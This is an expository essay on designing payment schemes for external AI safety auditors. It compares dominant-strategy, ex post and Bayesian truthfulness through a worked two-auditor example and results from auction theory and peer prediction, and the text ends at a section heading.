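# Dominant-strategy and Bayesian truthfulness in paying external AI safety auditors

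## What auditors are paid for, and two meanings of truthful

In an external AI safety audit, people who do not work for an AI company examine its model or the company itself. The auditors test the model, read whatever internal material the company will share, and report a finding. A finding may be a demonstrated flaw, a judgement that the model is safe or unsafe, or a probability that it will cause some harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies use such reports to confirm their own safety claims, add an independent method, and gain expertise they lack.

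Only the auditor knows what she saw, so if a different report would earn her more than an honest one, she has a reason to give it. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with private information, has two main standards for a payment scheme that removes this incentive. A scheme is dominant-strategy truthful if an honest report serves the auditor at least as well as any other, whatever the other auditors report. Bayesian truthfulness requires only that honesty be best for her on average, given what she believes the others saw and assuming they are honest too. The standard a developer can meet depends a good deal on who the auditors are and how they earn their living.

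### Who audits AI models, and who pays

The audited company usually pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an auditor's independence on a four-step scale, from self-review to an auditor whom another party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. It places most third-party algorithmic audits one step below the top, where a separate organisation does the work but the audited company pays for it. Commercial firms are moving into the field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, and *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the consultancy Accenture among Anthropic's evaluators.

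In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the most capable systems to verify developers' safety claims with deep access to non-public information. They write that developers who now grant such access mostly do so through bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether any existing fee depends on what the auditor finds.

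METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable models, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does receive access and tokens (free use of the models) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as "embedded" assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside the company for a time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

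An evaluator who works without a fee still depends on the company's consent. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they relied on redacted material. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. A conclusion drawn from such evidence is a judgement, and readers cannot check it directly without seeing the evidence.

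Governments also run their own institutes. Their international network, NAAIMES (2026), began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and includes nine countries and the European Union. Bounty hunters are freelancers who choose their own targets and are paid only when the developer accepts a flaw they report.

Demand for hired auditors is about to grow. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and settled some. By 31 December 2026 each of the six companies is to set up its own safety team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model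 safety", according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the dated commitments Stan lists covers how a company should choose its auditor or what the fee may depend on. It is also unclear whether an unpaid evaluator such as METR would count as a hired auditor.

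### What the evaluators' own rules allow

The closest thing to a professional code is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that comes with a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, issued it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or its direct competitors.

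Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds many gaps in these rules. The employment question doesn't cover a job that ended last month, a finished consulting contract or a pending job offer. If a competitor controls the evaluator, the rules require disclosure of any equity stake but don't expressly forbid the arrangement. No rule covers the evaluator's hope that the company will invite her back. Bak-Coleman's strongest example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". This is a hostile reading of the standard, but the wording of the question supports it, because someone in job talks can accurately answer "No". A job offer or a renewed invitation is a side interest, something an auditor gains from a particular report outside the payment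 scheme, and the scheme has to outweigh it.

An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) campaign, with more than a hundred signatories, goes further than disclosure. It urges that embedded evaluators take no money or other benefit that is "contingent on the evaluator's findings", so that companies cannot buy favorable findings. Taken literally, this condition also rules out nearly all of mechanism design, which rewards honesty by making payments depend on reports, and leaves only a flat fee or no fee. Others, including Brundage and colleagues and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, would rather change who pays.

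### Two auditors and one model

A payment scheme is a rule that determines each auditor's payment from all the auditors' reports and any later evidence, such as an incident or a repeated test. A flat fee is a payment scheme in which the reports don't affect the payment.

Suppose a developer asks two auditors, Ana and Ben, to examine the same model. Before any testing, everyone puts the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.2. Each auditor then privately observes a signal, either "flag" (unsafe) or "clear" (safe). Whether the model is safe or unsafe, each signal is correct with probability 0.8 and the auditors' errors are independent.

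The probability that the model is unsafe and Ana's test flags it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The probability that the model is safe and her test flags it anyway is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A flag therefore has probability 0.32, and a clear has probability 0.68. Since a flag is as likely to be false as true, an auditor who sees one should put the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.5. The model is unsafe and the test misses it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so after a clear she should put that probability at 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.059.

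Ana can use her own signal to estimate the chance that Ben saw a flag. Both see a flag with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16, and Ana sees one with probability 0.32, so if she sees a flag, the chance that Ben did too is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Ana sees a clear and Ben a flag with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and Ana sees a clear with probability 0.68, so if she sees a clear, the chance that Ben saw a flag is 0.16 / 0.68 ≈ 0.235.

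| What the auditors saw | Probability | Chance that the model is unsafe, given both signals |
|---|---|---|
| Both a flag | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Ana a flag, Ben a clear | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Ana a clear, Ben a flag | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Both a clear | 0.52 | 0.015 |

The gap between 0.5 and 0.235 makes peer prediction possible. Peer prediction means paying an auditor by comparing her report with a colleague's, without checking either against the truth.

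It is optimistic to assume that auditors' errors are independent, because auditors who rely on the same tools, or on the same AI model as an assistant, will tend to miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling, in which n auditors whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, any number of auditors is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. If Ana's and Ben's errors have that correlation, the chance that Ben also flags the model when Ana does rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the probability that the model is unsafe when both flag it falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The reports then predict each other better but reveal less about the model, which is a problem for anyone who pays auditors for agreeing.

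### Three standards of honesty

Ana receives t(a, b, e) when she reports a, Ben reports b and the later evidence is e. Ana saw signal s, Ben saw signal s′, and r is any report Ana might make instead of the honest one. E( … | s) is the average she expects, given s. For now, Ana cares only about the money.

A scheme is dominant-strategy truthful if, for every s and r, and for every habit β by which Ben turns what he saw into a report,

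E( t(s, β(s′), e) | s ) ≥ E( t(r, β(s′), e) | s ).

Suppose the truth about the model always comes out within a year, and the developer pays $1,000 for a "flag" if the model proves unsafe and $500 for a "clear" if it proves safe. After seeing a flag, Ana expects $500 from reporting it and $250 from reporting a clear. After seeing a clear, she expects about $471 from reporting it and $59 from reporting a flag. Her pay doesn't depend on Ben's report, so these amounts are the same whether he is honest, lazy or malicious.

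A scheme is Bayesian truthful if honesty is best on average when Ben is honest. For every s and r,

E( t(s, s′, e) | s ) ≥ E( t(r, s′, e) | s ).

Here the developer does not need later evidence. Suppose each auditor receives $2,000 if both report a flag, $1,000 if both report a clear, and nothing if they disagree. If Ana has a flag to report, she expects 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000 from honesty and $500 from reporting a clear. If she has a clear, she expects $765 from honesty and $471 from a false flag. But if Ben always reports a clear without looking, Ana earns nothing from an honest flag and $1,000 from reporting a clear.

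Ex post truthfulness asks that honesty be best for every combination of signals, provided that Ben is honest:

E( t(s, s′, e) | s, s′ ) ≥ E( t(r, s′, e) | s, s′ ).

Ana would then stand by her report even after reading Ben's notes. The matching scheme fails this test, because if Ana had a flag and learned that Ben had a clear, she would want to switch. A scheme that passes needs later evidence. The developer could combine the two reports into one probability, as in the last column of the table, and pay both auditors by a proper scoring rule, which makes the expected payment highest when the probability is correct. If Ben is honest, a false report from Ana can only move the combined probability away from the correct one. But if Ben reported the opposite of what he saw, Ana would do better to misreport a flag, because her lie would partly cancel his. This scheme is therefore ex post truthful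 but not dominant-strategy truthful.

In many textbook problems, dominance is the strongest of these properties and implies the rest. When payment depends on later evidence, dominance need not imply ex post truthfulness, though each still implies the Bayesian property. Under the scheme that pays $1,000 or $500 according to how the model turns out, Ana reports the flag she saw because she has not seen Ben's result. If she learned that Ben's result was clear, she would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 0.2, and reporting "clear" would earn her $400 on average, compared with $200 for "flag".

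Without later evidence, Ana's pay can depend only on the two reports. If she saw a flag, dominance requires t(flag, b) ≥ t(clear, b) for whatever b Ben reports; if she saw a clear, it requires the reverse. Both can hold only when the two sums are equal, so her own report cannot affect her pay. The same argument applies to ex post truthfulness. A flat fee meets the requirement, but it gives Ana no financial reason to report truthfully or to misreport, so the smallest side interest decides what she reports. Bayesian schemes avoid this restriction because Ana weighs the same payments with different probabilities, 0.5 after a flag and 0.235 after a clear.

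Whether Ana does best by reporting truthfully therefore depends on those probabilities. Theorists usually assume a common prior, meaning that all parties start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed. Suppose Ana privately believes that only 2 per cent of such models are unsafe. After getting a flag, she would put the chance that Ben also got one at 0.245, so under the matching scheme she would do better to report a clear.

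The revelation principle allows a designer who wants to know what any scheme could achieve to consider only truthful ones. A truthful scheme can produce any result that another scheme produces when auditors respond in the way that suits them best. It does this by asking auditors directly for their signals and making honesty their best response.

### Budgets and losses

Besides honesty, a developer wants budget balance, which means that the payments add up to a sum fixed in advance, with no outside subsidy and no money left over. The matching scheme is far from balanced, because the developer pays $4,000 for two flags, $2,000 for two clears, and nothing when the auditors disagree.

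Auditors have to be willing to take the job. Interim individual rationality means that an auditor expects to gain from taking part when she decides to, though she may lose in some outcomes. Ex post individual rationality is stricter and means that an honest auditor never ends up worse off than if she had stayed out. Suppose the audit costs Ana $600 in time and computing. Under the matching scheme she can expect 0.16 × $2,000 + 0.52 × $1,000 = $840, so she has reason to accept. But with probability 0.32 she and Ben honestly disagree, and she loses $600.

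### Costs and effort

An auditor may hide what she found, what the audit cost her, and how hard she looked. Hiding cost or effort is a separate problem from hiding findings, but it matters here when it interferes with reporting those findings honestly.

Auction theory handles hidden costs fairly well. If the developer gives the contract to the lowest bidder and pays her the second-lowest bid, quoting her true cost is a dominant strategy for each bidder. This payment rule works because a bidder's cost affects what the contract is worth to her. What Ana saw in her tests does not affect what a dollar is worth to her, so the developer can distinguish honest reports from false ones only by using Ben's report or later evidence.

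Hidden effort is a more serious problem. The example's 0.8 accuracy assumes that Ana ran the tests. If she skips them and reports "clear", she still collects $1,000 whenever Ben also reports "clear", which averages $680. Testing and reporting honestly raises her average payment to $840, but the extra $160 doesn't cover the $600 that testing costs her. Under the matching scheme, an auditor who has already run the tests therefore does best by reporting honestly, but one who hasn't started does best by skipping them. To make testing worthwhile for Ana, the developer would have to multiply both payments by more than 3.75, to over $7,500 each for matching flags and over $3,750 each for matching clears.

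## The case for schemes in which honesty is best whatever others do

The matching scheme makes Ana honest only if she thinks the chance that Ben will report a flag is above one third when she sees a flag and below one third when she sees a clear. She meets both conditions if she shares the example's probabilities, but not if she believes that only 2 per cent of such models are unsafe. The developer can't tell which she believes, so economists who favour dominant-strategy schemes want a payment rule that works in both cases.

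### Wilson's objection, and a theorem about beliefs

The case usually starts from a 1987 paper by Robert Wilson, an auction theorist at Stanford. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The rules of an auction can be treated as common knowledge because the auctioneer announces them. Wilson objected that game theorists went much further and also treated one player's probability estimate of another's information as common knowledge. He expected the field to progress through "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" (quoted in Brooks and Du, 2021, *Tutorial on Robust Auction Design*). Brooks and Du call the common prior "somewhat controversial" and say its two main benefits are that it makes the analysis tractable and lets the theorist measure everyone's welfare, including the designer's, with one set of probabilities.

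Ana, Ben and the developer can all read the audit contract, but they can only estimate the starting probability of 0.2, the accuracy of 0.8 and the independence of the errors. The calculation behind the matching scheme uses all three estimates. Ana must also expect Ben to be honest. Since the same scheme pays Ben, his honesty depends on what he believes about her, which depends in turn on what he thinks she believes about him. Under a dominant-strategy scheme, Ana can decide what to report without any opinion of Ben, and the developer can predict her report from her signal alone.

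A developer might seek the same security from a weaker standard, requiring only that honesty be best on average, whatever the auditors believe about each other. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, studied when this standard amounts to ex post truthfulness.

For a fixed payment rule, the two requirements are equivalent. If honesty is best for Ana at every combination of signals, it is also best on average, however she weights the combinations. Conversely, if honesty is best under every belief, it is best when Ana is certain that Ben saw a flag, whatever she saw herself. Her average then has only one term, so honesty must be best when Ben did see a flag. The same argument works for each signal Ben could have. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban (2018), in *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games*, prove more generally that a set of strategies is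 an equilibrium for all priors exactly when it is an equilibrium at every combination of private information.

Bergemann and Morris give the designer more freedom by letting her write a different payment rule for each set of beliefs. This freedom still does not help her in the environments they call separable, where she has settled on one decision for each combination of signals and can set each person's payment without regard to what the others receive. Brooks and Du explain why by considering, for each signal Ben might have, the situation in which everyone knows Ben's signal and only Ana's is in doubt. Some payment rule makes Ana honest in each of these situations. The designer can pay Ana by whichever of these rules fits Ben's report, and the combined rule is ex post truthful.

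Separability matters because, if the payments have to add up to a fixed sum, the rules that suit Ana and Ben individually may not fit the budget together. Bergemann and Morris find that the equivalence fails in some environments with budget balance. It can also fail when the designer would accept more than one outcome. In Bergemann and Morris's example, as Brooks and Du explain it, the designer accepts either *a* or *b* when player 1 is of a certain type. Player 1 then prefers *a* in one state of player 2's information and *b* in the other, and player 2 has the opposite preferences. Letting player 1 choose works under any beliefs, because he picks the outcome he thinks is better and the designer accepts both. No rule works ex post. Player 2 lies if the choice follows player 2's information in the way player 1 would like, and player 1 sometimes wishes he had misreported his own type if the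 choice ignores that information.

Ex post truthfulness is equivalent to dominant-strategy truthfulness when values are private, meaning that each person's payoff from a given outcome depends only on her own information. What Ben saw then affects Ana's payoff only through his report, so she need not assume that the report is honest. An auditor who cares only about money, and whose pay depends only on the reports, has private values, though the case is unusual because even her own signal doesn't affect what a payment is worth to her. Once pay depends on later evidence, Ben's signal helps predict that evidence, and the two standards are no longer equivalent.

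### Why reports alone cannot reward honesty

In this odd case, the earlier argument about flags and clears extends to signals of any kind. Let *x* and *y* be any two signals that Ana might see, let *b* be Ben's report, and let t(r, b) be what Ana receives when she reports r. Dominance has to hold whatever habit Ben follows, including the habit of reporting *b* regardless of what he saw. So if Ana saw *x*,

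t(x, b) ≥ t(y, b),

and if she saw *y*,

t(y, b) ≥ t(x, b).

Together these give t(x, b) = t(y, b). Since *x*, *y* and *b* were arbitrary, Ana's pay can depend on Ben's report but not on her own.

Asking Ana more questions doesn't help, even about her confidence, her beliefs about Ben or her beliefs about his beliefs. For any given answer from Ben, Ana ranks the available payments in the same order whatever she has found or believes. If her honest answers are a best reply to Ben's both after a flag and after a clear, then both sets of answers must earn the highest payment available. Adding more auditors doesn't help either, because *b* can stand for all the other auditors' reports.

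Ex post truthfulness gives the same result by almost the same argument. Ben is now honest, so *b* is what he actually saw. As long as Ana could have seen either *x* or *y* alongside it, both inequalities apply again. In the example, all four combinations of flag and clear have positive probability, so her pay again does not depend on her own report. The result can fail only if some combinations never occur. If Ana's and Ben's signals always agreed, the developer could pay only for agreement, and neither auditor would regret honesty after seeing the other's notes. Ben's report would then be a perfect check on Ana's. With independent errors, any error rate above zero makes the missing combinations possible again.

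Any stronger incentive therefore needs either information beyond the reports or assumptions by the developer about beliefs. Later evidence works because Ana assigns it different probabilities after different signals, and scoring rules use this difference. Peer prediction instead relies on assumptions that restrict beliefs, as the matching scheme does with its threshold of one third.

Under a flat fee, neither auditor loses by telling the truth, so in theory the developer can carry out any deployment rule, such as releasing the model only if both auditors report a clear. But the fee also leaves Ana indifferent between reports, so in practice a small side interest can change hers. A defender of dominance can reply that indifference is still better than a reason to lie, and the matching scheme gives the sceptical Ana a reason to lie.

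The strength of this reply depends on the assumption that Ana cares only about money. Suppose a report of "clear" would bring her $300 in future work, and that she would give up $400 to avoid making a false report. Let d be the extra amount that the developer pays for a flag. After seeing a flag, she is honest if d ≥ 300 − 400 = −100. After seeing a clear, she is honest if d ≤ 300 + 400 = 700. A flat fee (d = 0) is within this range, so it keeps her honest whatever Ben does. If she would give up only $200 to avoid lying, the range runs from $100 to $500, so a flat fee fails but a modest premium for flags works. If lying doesn't trouble her at all, d must be exactly $300, so the developer would have to know her side interest exactly. A developer using a dominant-strategy scheme doesn't have to guess what Ana believes about Ben, but it may still have to guess what she stands to gain elsewhere.

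### When dominance costs nothing

Honesty is much easier to secure when an auditor's hidden information is about its costs. Suppose Ana and a rival firm compete for an audit contract, and each has a private cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000, independently of the other's. The developer could hire the lower bidder and pay the winner's own bid. In equilibrium, each firm then bids halfway between its cost and $1,000. If Ana's cost is $600, she bids $800 and has a 0.4 probability of winning $200, for an expected gain of $80. To bid well, she has to know how the rival's cost is distributed and trust the rival to make the same calculation.

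If the developer instead pays the winner the losing bid, Ana's dominant strategy is to bid $600. She wins with probability 0.4 and receives $800 on average when she wins, so her expected gain is again $80. Making honesty a dominant strategy changes neither which firm does the audit nor what the developer pays on average.

*Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two theorems that extend this well beyond the example. Manelli and Vincent (2010) showed that, when participants' types (everything each one privately knows) are independent, a Bayesian truthful auction has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives each type of bidder the same expected chance of winning and the same expected payment. Gershkov and colleagues (2013) proved a similar result for more general collective decisions, where the counterpart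 preserves each type's expected utility and the expected total surplus. These counterparts match the originals on average, but not necessarily in each case.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, worked out how far the second kind of equivalence reaches. Fix how each type values each prize, and let everything else vary: the number of people, the alternatives, the independent probabilities. Every Bayesian truthful scheme then has a dominant-strategy counterpart exactly when the value of prize x to type t has the form

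u(t, x) = M(t) f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

The last two terms don't affect how types differ in their choices, because m(t) is the same for every prize and g(x) is the same for every type. Types choose differently only because they differ in the single number M(t). The formula fits an auditor whose private information is her hourly cost. In her case, M(t) is that cost, up to sign, and f(x) is the number of hours contract x requires.

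An auditor who privately knows both her staff costs and her computing costs usually doesn't fit the formula. One type of auditor is cheaper for a contract heavy on interviews and another for a contract heavy on automated testing, so no single number ranks them for both. Whitmeyer proves that for any pattern of values that violates the formula, there is a setting with two people and three alternatives where some Bayesian scheme has no dominant-strategy counterpart, even one that decides by lottery. This can't happen with only two types or only two prizes, but with three or more of each, almost every pattern violates the formula (those that satisfy it have measure zero). A developer therefore loses nothing by requiring a dominant-strategy scheme if it sorts auditors by one cost figure, but may lose something if it offers a varied menu of contracts. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss.

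Ana's signal has no effect on how she values money, so M(t) is constant and the formula holds trivially. But Whitmeyer's result, like the two earlier theorems, assumes that types are independent, and the auditors' signals in the example aren't. If they were, Ana would put the chance of a flag from Ben at 0.32 whatever she had seen. Her two honesty conditions would then compare the same two averages in opposite directions, just as the dominance inequalities compare the same two sums. Her expected pay would therefore be the same for either report, and the Bayesian standard would achieve no more than the dominant one.

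Because the auditors' signals are correlated, Ana expects to earn twice as much from an honest flag as from a false clear under the matching scheme. No dominant-strategy scheme based on reports alone can create any such gap. The developer can't avoid correlation by choosing different auditors, because when errors are independent, as in the example, two tests of the same model give unrelated signals only if at least one of the tests is worthless. Bachrach and colleagues note that the equivalence also fails for auctions when bidders' values are correlated in a known way, because a seller can usually use the correlation to take the entire surplus, as Crémer and McLean showed in the 1980s.

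A tight budget can also prevent trades that would benefit both sides. In a trade between one buyer and one seller, only posted prices satisfy dominance, budget balance and voluntary participation, as Börgers and Li (2018) recall in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*. If a third party sets the price of an audit at $800, a developer that values it at $700 refuses, although Ana could do the work for $600. Börgers and Li propose a price cap, under which the seller may ask for less than the fixed price. Ana could then offer $650, and both sides would gain. She would need some idea of what the developer would pay, but not of what the developer believes about her. The price cap allows more trade but gives up a little of what Wilson wanted.

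### Auctions and the worst possible beliefs

Wilson's argument has a gap. A designer who doesn't know what people believe could ask them, so the less she is willing to assume, the more she should ask and the more complicated her mechanism should become. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, try to explain why she might choose a simple mechanism anyway.

Chung and Ely consider an auctioneer who has good data on what bidders are willing to pay but none on what they believe about each other. A dominant-strategy auction earns the same expected revenue whatever the bidders believe. A more complicated auction may earn more under some beliefs and less under others. Chung and Ely prove that, under a condition they call regularity, there is a worst-case pattern of beliefs under which no auction, however complicated, earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction.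 An auctioneer who judges each auction by its worst case can therefore do no better than the best dominant-strategy auction.

The working-paper version, Chung and Ely's *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (2004), has an example with two bidders. Bidder 1 values the object at 4 or 9, and bidder 2 values it at 5 or 11.

| | Bidder 1 values it at 4 | Bidder 1 values it at 9 |
|---|---|---|
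| Bidder 2 values it at 11 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bidder 2 values it at 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best dominant-strategy auction sells to bidder 2 at 11 if he will pay that, otherwise to bidder 1 at 9 if she will, and otherwise to nobody. It earns 0.4 × 11 + 0.3 × 9 = 7.1 on average.

Suppose that when bidder 1's value is 4, she puts the chance that bidder 2 has the high value at 0.4, while the auctioneer puts it at 0.5. Two people who disagree about a probability can usually find a bet that both like. Here, the auctioneer could pay bidder 1 a sum of 1 if bidder 2's value is low and collect 1.2 from her if it is high. Bidder 1 expects to gain 0.12 and the auctioneer expects to gain 0.10. But when bidder 1's value is 9, she likes the bet even more, because she puts the chance at only 0.25. She earns nothing from the auction itself, so she claims a value of 4 to get the bet. The auctioneer then loses 0.45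 on her, and loses 0.12 on average over both cases. Chung and Ely chose the beliefs so that every such attempt fails.

Regularity is a real restriction, though auction theorists often assume something like it. With two bidders who each have two possible values, it holds if each bidder's low value is below the other's high value, so that neither is clearly stronger. Chung and Ely give an example outside the regular case in which no auctioneer who maximises expected revenue would choose a dominant-strategy scheme, whatever she thought the bidders believed. *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) extends the positive result to collective decisions with private values, under a further condition. *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2017) has a similar result for ex post schemes when one person's value depends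 on another's information, provided this dependence is "only cardinal".

Tilman Börgers thought the worst-case argument was too weak, because an auction that ties with every rival in the worst case may still earn less than one of them in every other case. *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017), his comment on Chung and Ely, adds side bets to the dominant-strategy auction, so that bidders with different beliefs can wager with each other and the auctioneer can take a share. Since she loses nothing if nobody bets, the enlarged auction earns at least as much under all beliefs and more under some, so even a cautious auctioneer has no reason to prefer the plain one. Chung and Ely's theorem still holds, but it no longer singles out dominance as the best choice.

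The newest defence comes from Bachrach and colleagues in October 2026. Chung and Ely fix the distribution of values and vary what bidders believe about it, whereas Bachrach and colleagues let the bidders share a common prior that the seller doesn't know. The seller knows only a summary figure, such as the average of the second-highest value among the bidders. An ordinary second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, earns exactly that average whatever the distribution. Bachrach and colleagues also find a distribution with the same average under which even a seller who knew the full distribution could earn no more from any Bayesian truthful auction. The dominant-strategy auction therefore gives the best possible revenue guarantee.

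If the seller knows only the average of the highest value, a second-price auction with a random minimum price gives the best guarantee. A fixed minimum would do badly if many bidders' values fell just below it. Both results hold even when bidders' values are correlated, as long as the seller doesn't know how. Crémer and McLean's seller took the whole surplus because she knew the pattern of correlation, and a seller who doesn't know it cannot count on doing the same.

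These theorems are about selling an object, and they transfer poorly to buying findings. A dominant-strategy auction earns the seller money, so a guarantee of matching that revenue is worth having. With no later evidence, the developer's best dominant-strategy scheme is a flat fee. The worst-case argument is easy to copy. If Ana puts the chance of a flag from Ben at 0.32 whatever she saw, no scheme based on reports alone gives her a positive reason to be honest, so none improves on the flat fee. But matching the flat fee guarantees the developer only that Ana is indifferent between honesty and lying. The auction results support dominance for the part of an audit that resembles an auction, where firms with private costs compete for the contract.

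### Findings with several dimensions

Under ex post truthfulness, Ana has to trust Ben's honesty but need not assume anything about what he saw. This requirement can severely limit the developer's choice of decision rule when auditors care about the decision itself and their signals have several dimensions, such as how severe a flaw is and how easily someone could exploit it. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation*, proved that when signals have several dimensions and each person's payoff depends on the others' signals too, for almost all such payoffs the only deterministic rules that can be implemented ex post are constant, meaning the developer would have to make the same decision whatever the auditors reported.

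Suppose the developer must either release a model or hold it back, and both auditors have a stake in the choice. For any given signal of Ben's, two reports from Ana that lead to the same decision must pay her the same, or she would always give the better-paid one. So her payment can change only when the decision changes, and she must be indifferent between release and delay at any signal where it does. If her signal is a single number, the decision changes at one point, and the developer can usually set one payment difference that makes her indifferent there. If her signal has two dimensions, the decision changes along a curve, and the same payment difference must make her indifferent everywhere on it. Ben must also be indifferent wherever his signal changes the decision, which puts a second set of requirements on the same boundary between release and delay. Across all the signals the auditors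 might have, the two sets can almost never both be met unless the decision is the same whatever the signals.

"Almost all" leaves out an auditor with no stake in the release. She is indifferent to the decision whatever the findings, and a flat fee keeps her indifferent, so any decision rule remains possible in theory. The theorem applies to auditors who care about the decision, for example because they own shares in the developer or campaign against releasing the model, and whose stake depends on what the other auditors found. Asking these auditors for a one-dimensional finding, such as a single severity score, doesn't restore the conditions for ex post truthfulness, because they still privately know more than the score conveys.

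## The case for schemes that rely on shared beliefs

Without later evidence to check an auditor's report against, a developer who insists on dominant-strategy truthfulness can offer only a flat fee. Economists who favour Bayesian schemes argue that safety work often produces no such evidence in time, and that a flat fee gives auditors no reason to look hard.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment schemes for reports that the buyer cannot check, and describes when the problem arises. A decision can remove the evidence, as when a developer holds back a model because its auditors call it unsafe, and nobody learns what the model would have done. Long-term forecasts are settled too late to pay anyone. The worst case is a disaster that would also wipe out the reward. An adviser whom a firm will pay only if it survives the quarter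 does best to report zero risk of bankruptcy, and an auditor has much the same incentive if the incident she is asked about would ruin the developer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) similarly proposes scoring forecasters in tournaments partly on how well they predict each other's judgements, because feedback on existential risk is so slow.

A flat fee doesn't encourage effort either. If the developer pays Ana $840 whatever she reports, she keeps the money whether she runs $600 worth of tests or invents a result. A conscientious auditor will test anyway, but not because of the fee. Basing Ana's pay on how her report compares with Ben's gives her a financial reason to test where there is no other evidence to check her report against. Lehmann would use such comparisons only where the developer can't base pay on the truth.

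### Turning a report into a forecast

The standard method comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), published in *Management Science* in 2005. They had product reviewers and academic referees in mind, and first rejected the simpler scheme of paying people for agreeing with each other. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if she is rewarded for agreement, she will keep quiet about what happened.

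Ana has the same problem if the developer pays equally for matching flags and matching clears. After seeing a flag, she puts the chance that Ben also saw one at exactly 0.5, so she is indifferent between reporting a flag and reporting a clear. If only 10 per cent of such models were unsafe, that chance would be 0.38 and she would report a clear. The matching scheme avoids this only because the developer chose its payments to suit the probabilities.

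Miller and colleagues found a general way to choose them. The developer works out what Ana's report implies about Ben's, treats the result as her forecast, and pays her for its accuracy. A flag becomes a forecast of 0.5 that Ben will report a flag, and a clear becomes a forecast of 0.235. Any strictly proper scoring rule will do. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast q earns

2q − q² − (1 − q)² if Ben reports a flag, and

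2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if he reports a clear.

At $1,000 a point, Ana's payments are as follows.

| Ana's report | Forecast that Ben reports a flag | Payment if he does | Payment if he reports a clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.5 | $500 | $500 |
| Clear | 0.235 | −$170 | $889 |

If Ben is honest, she can expect these averages:

| What Ana saw | Expected pay for reporting a flag | Expected pay for reporting a clear |
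|---|---|---|
| Flag | $500 | $360 |
| Clear | $500 | $640 |

Honesty earns her $140 more in both cases. If the true chance of a flag from Ben is p, the forecast q has an expected score of

p² + (1 − p)² − 2(p − q)².

The last term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. A lie replaces one of the two forecasts with the other, so Ana loses 2 × (0.5 − 0.235)², or about 0.14 points, whichever way she lies. If p is the probability she assigns to Ben reporting a flag, she breaks even when $500 = $889 − $1,059p. This gives p ≈ 0.368, halfway between the two forecasts, and a flag report pays more exactly when p is above that.

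Ana only has to report what she saw. The developer computes the forecast for her, but she has to trust the developer to do so correctly.

### What the method assumes

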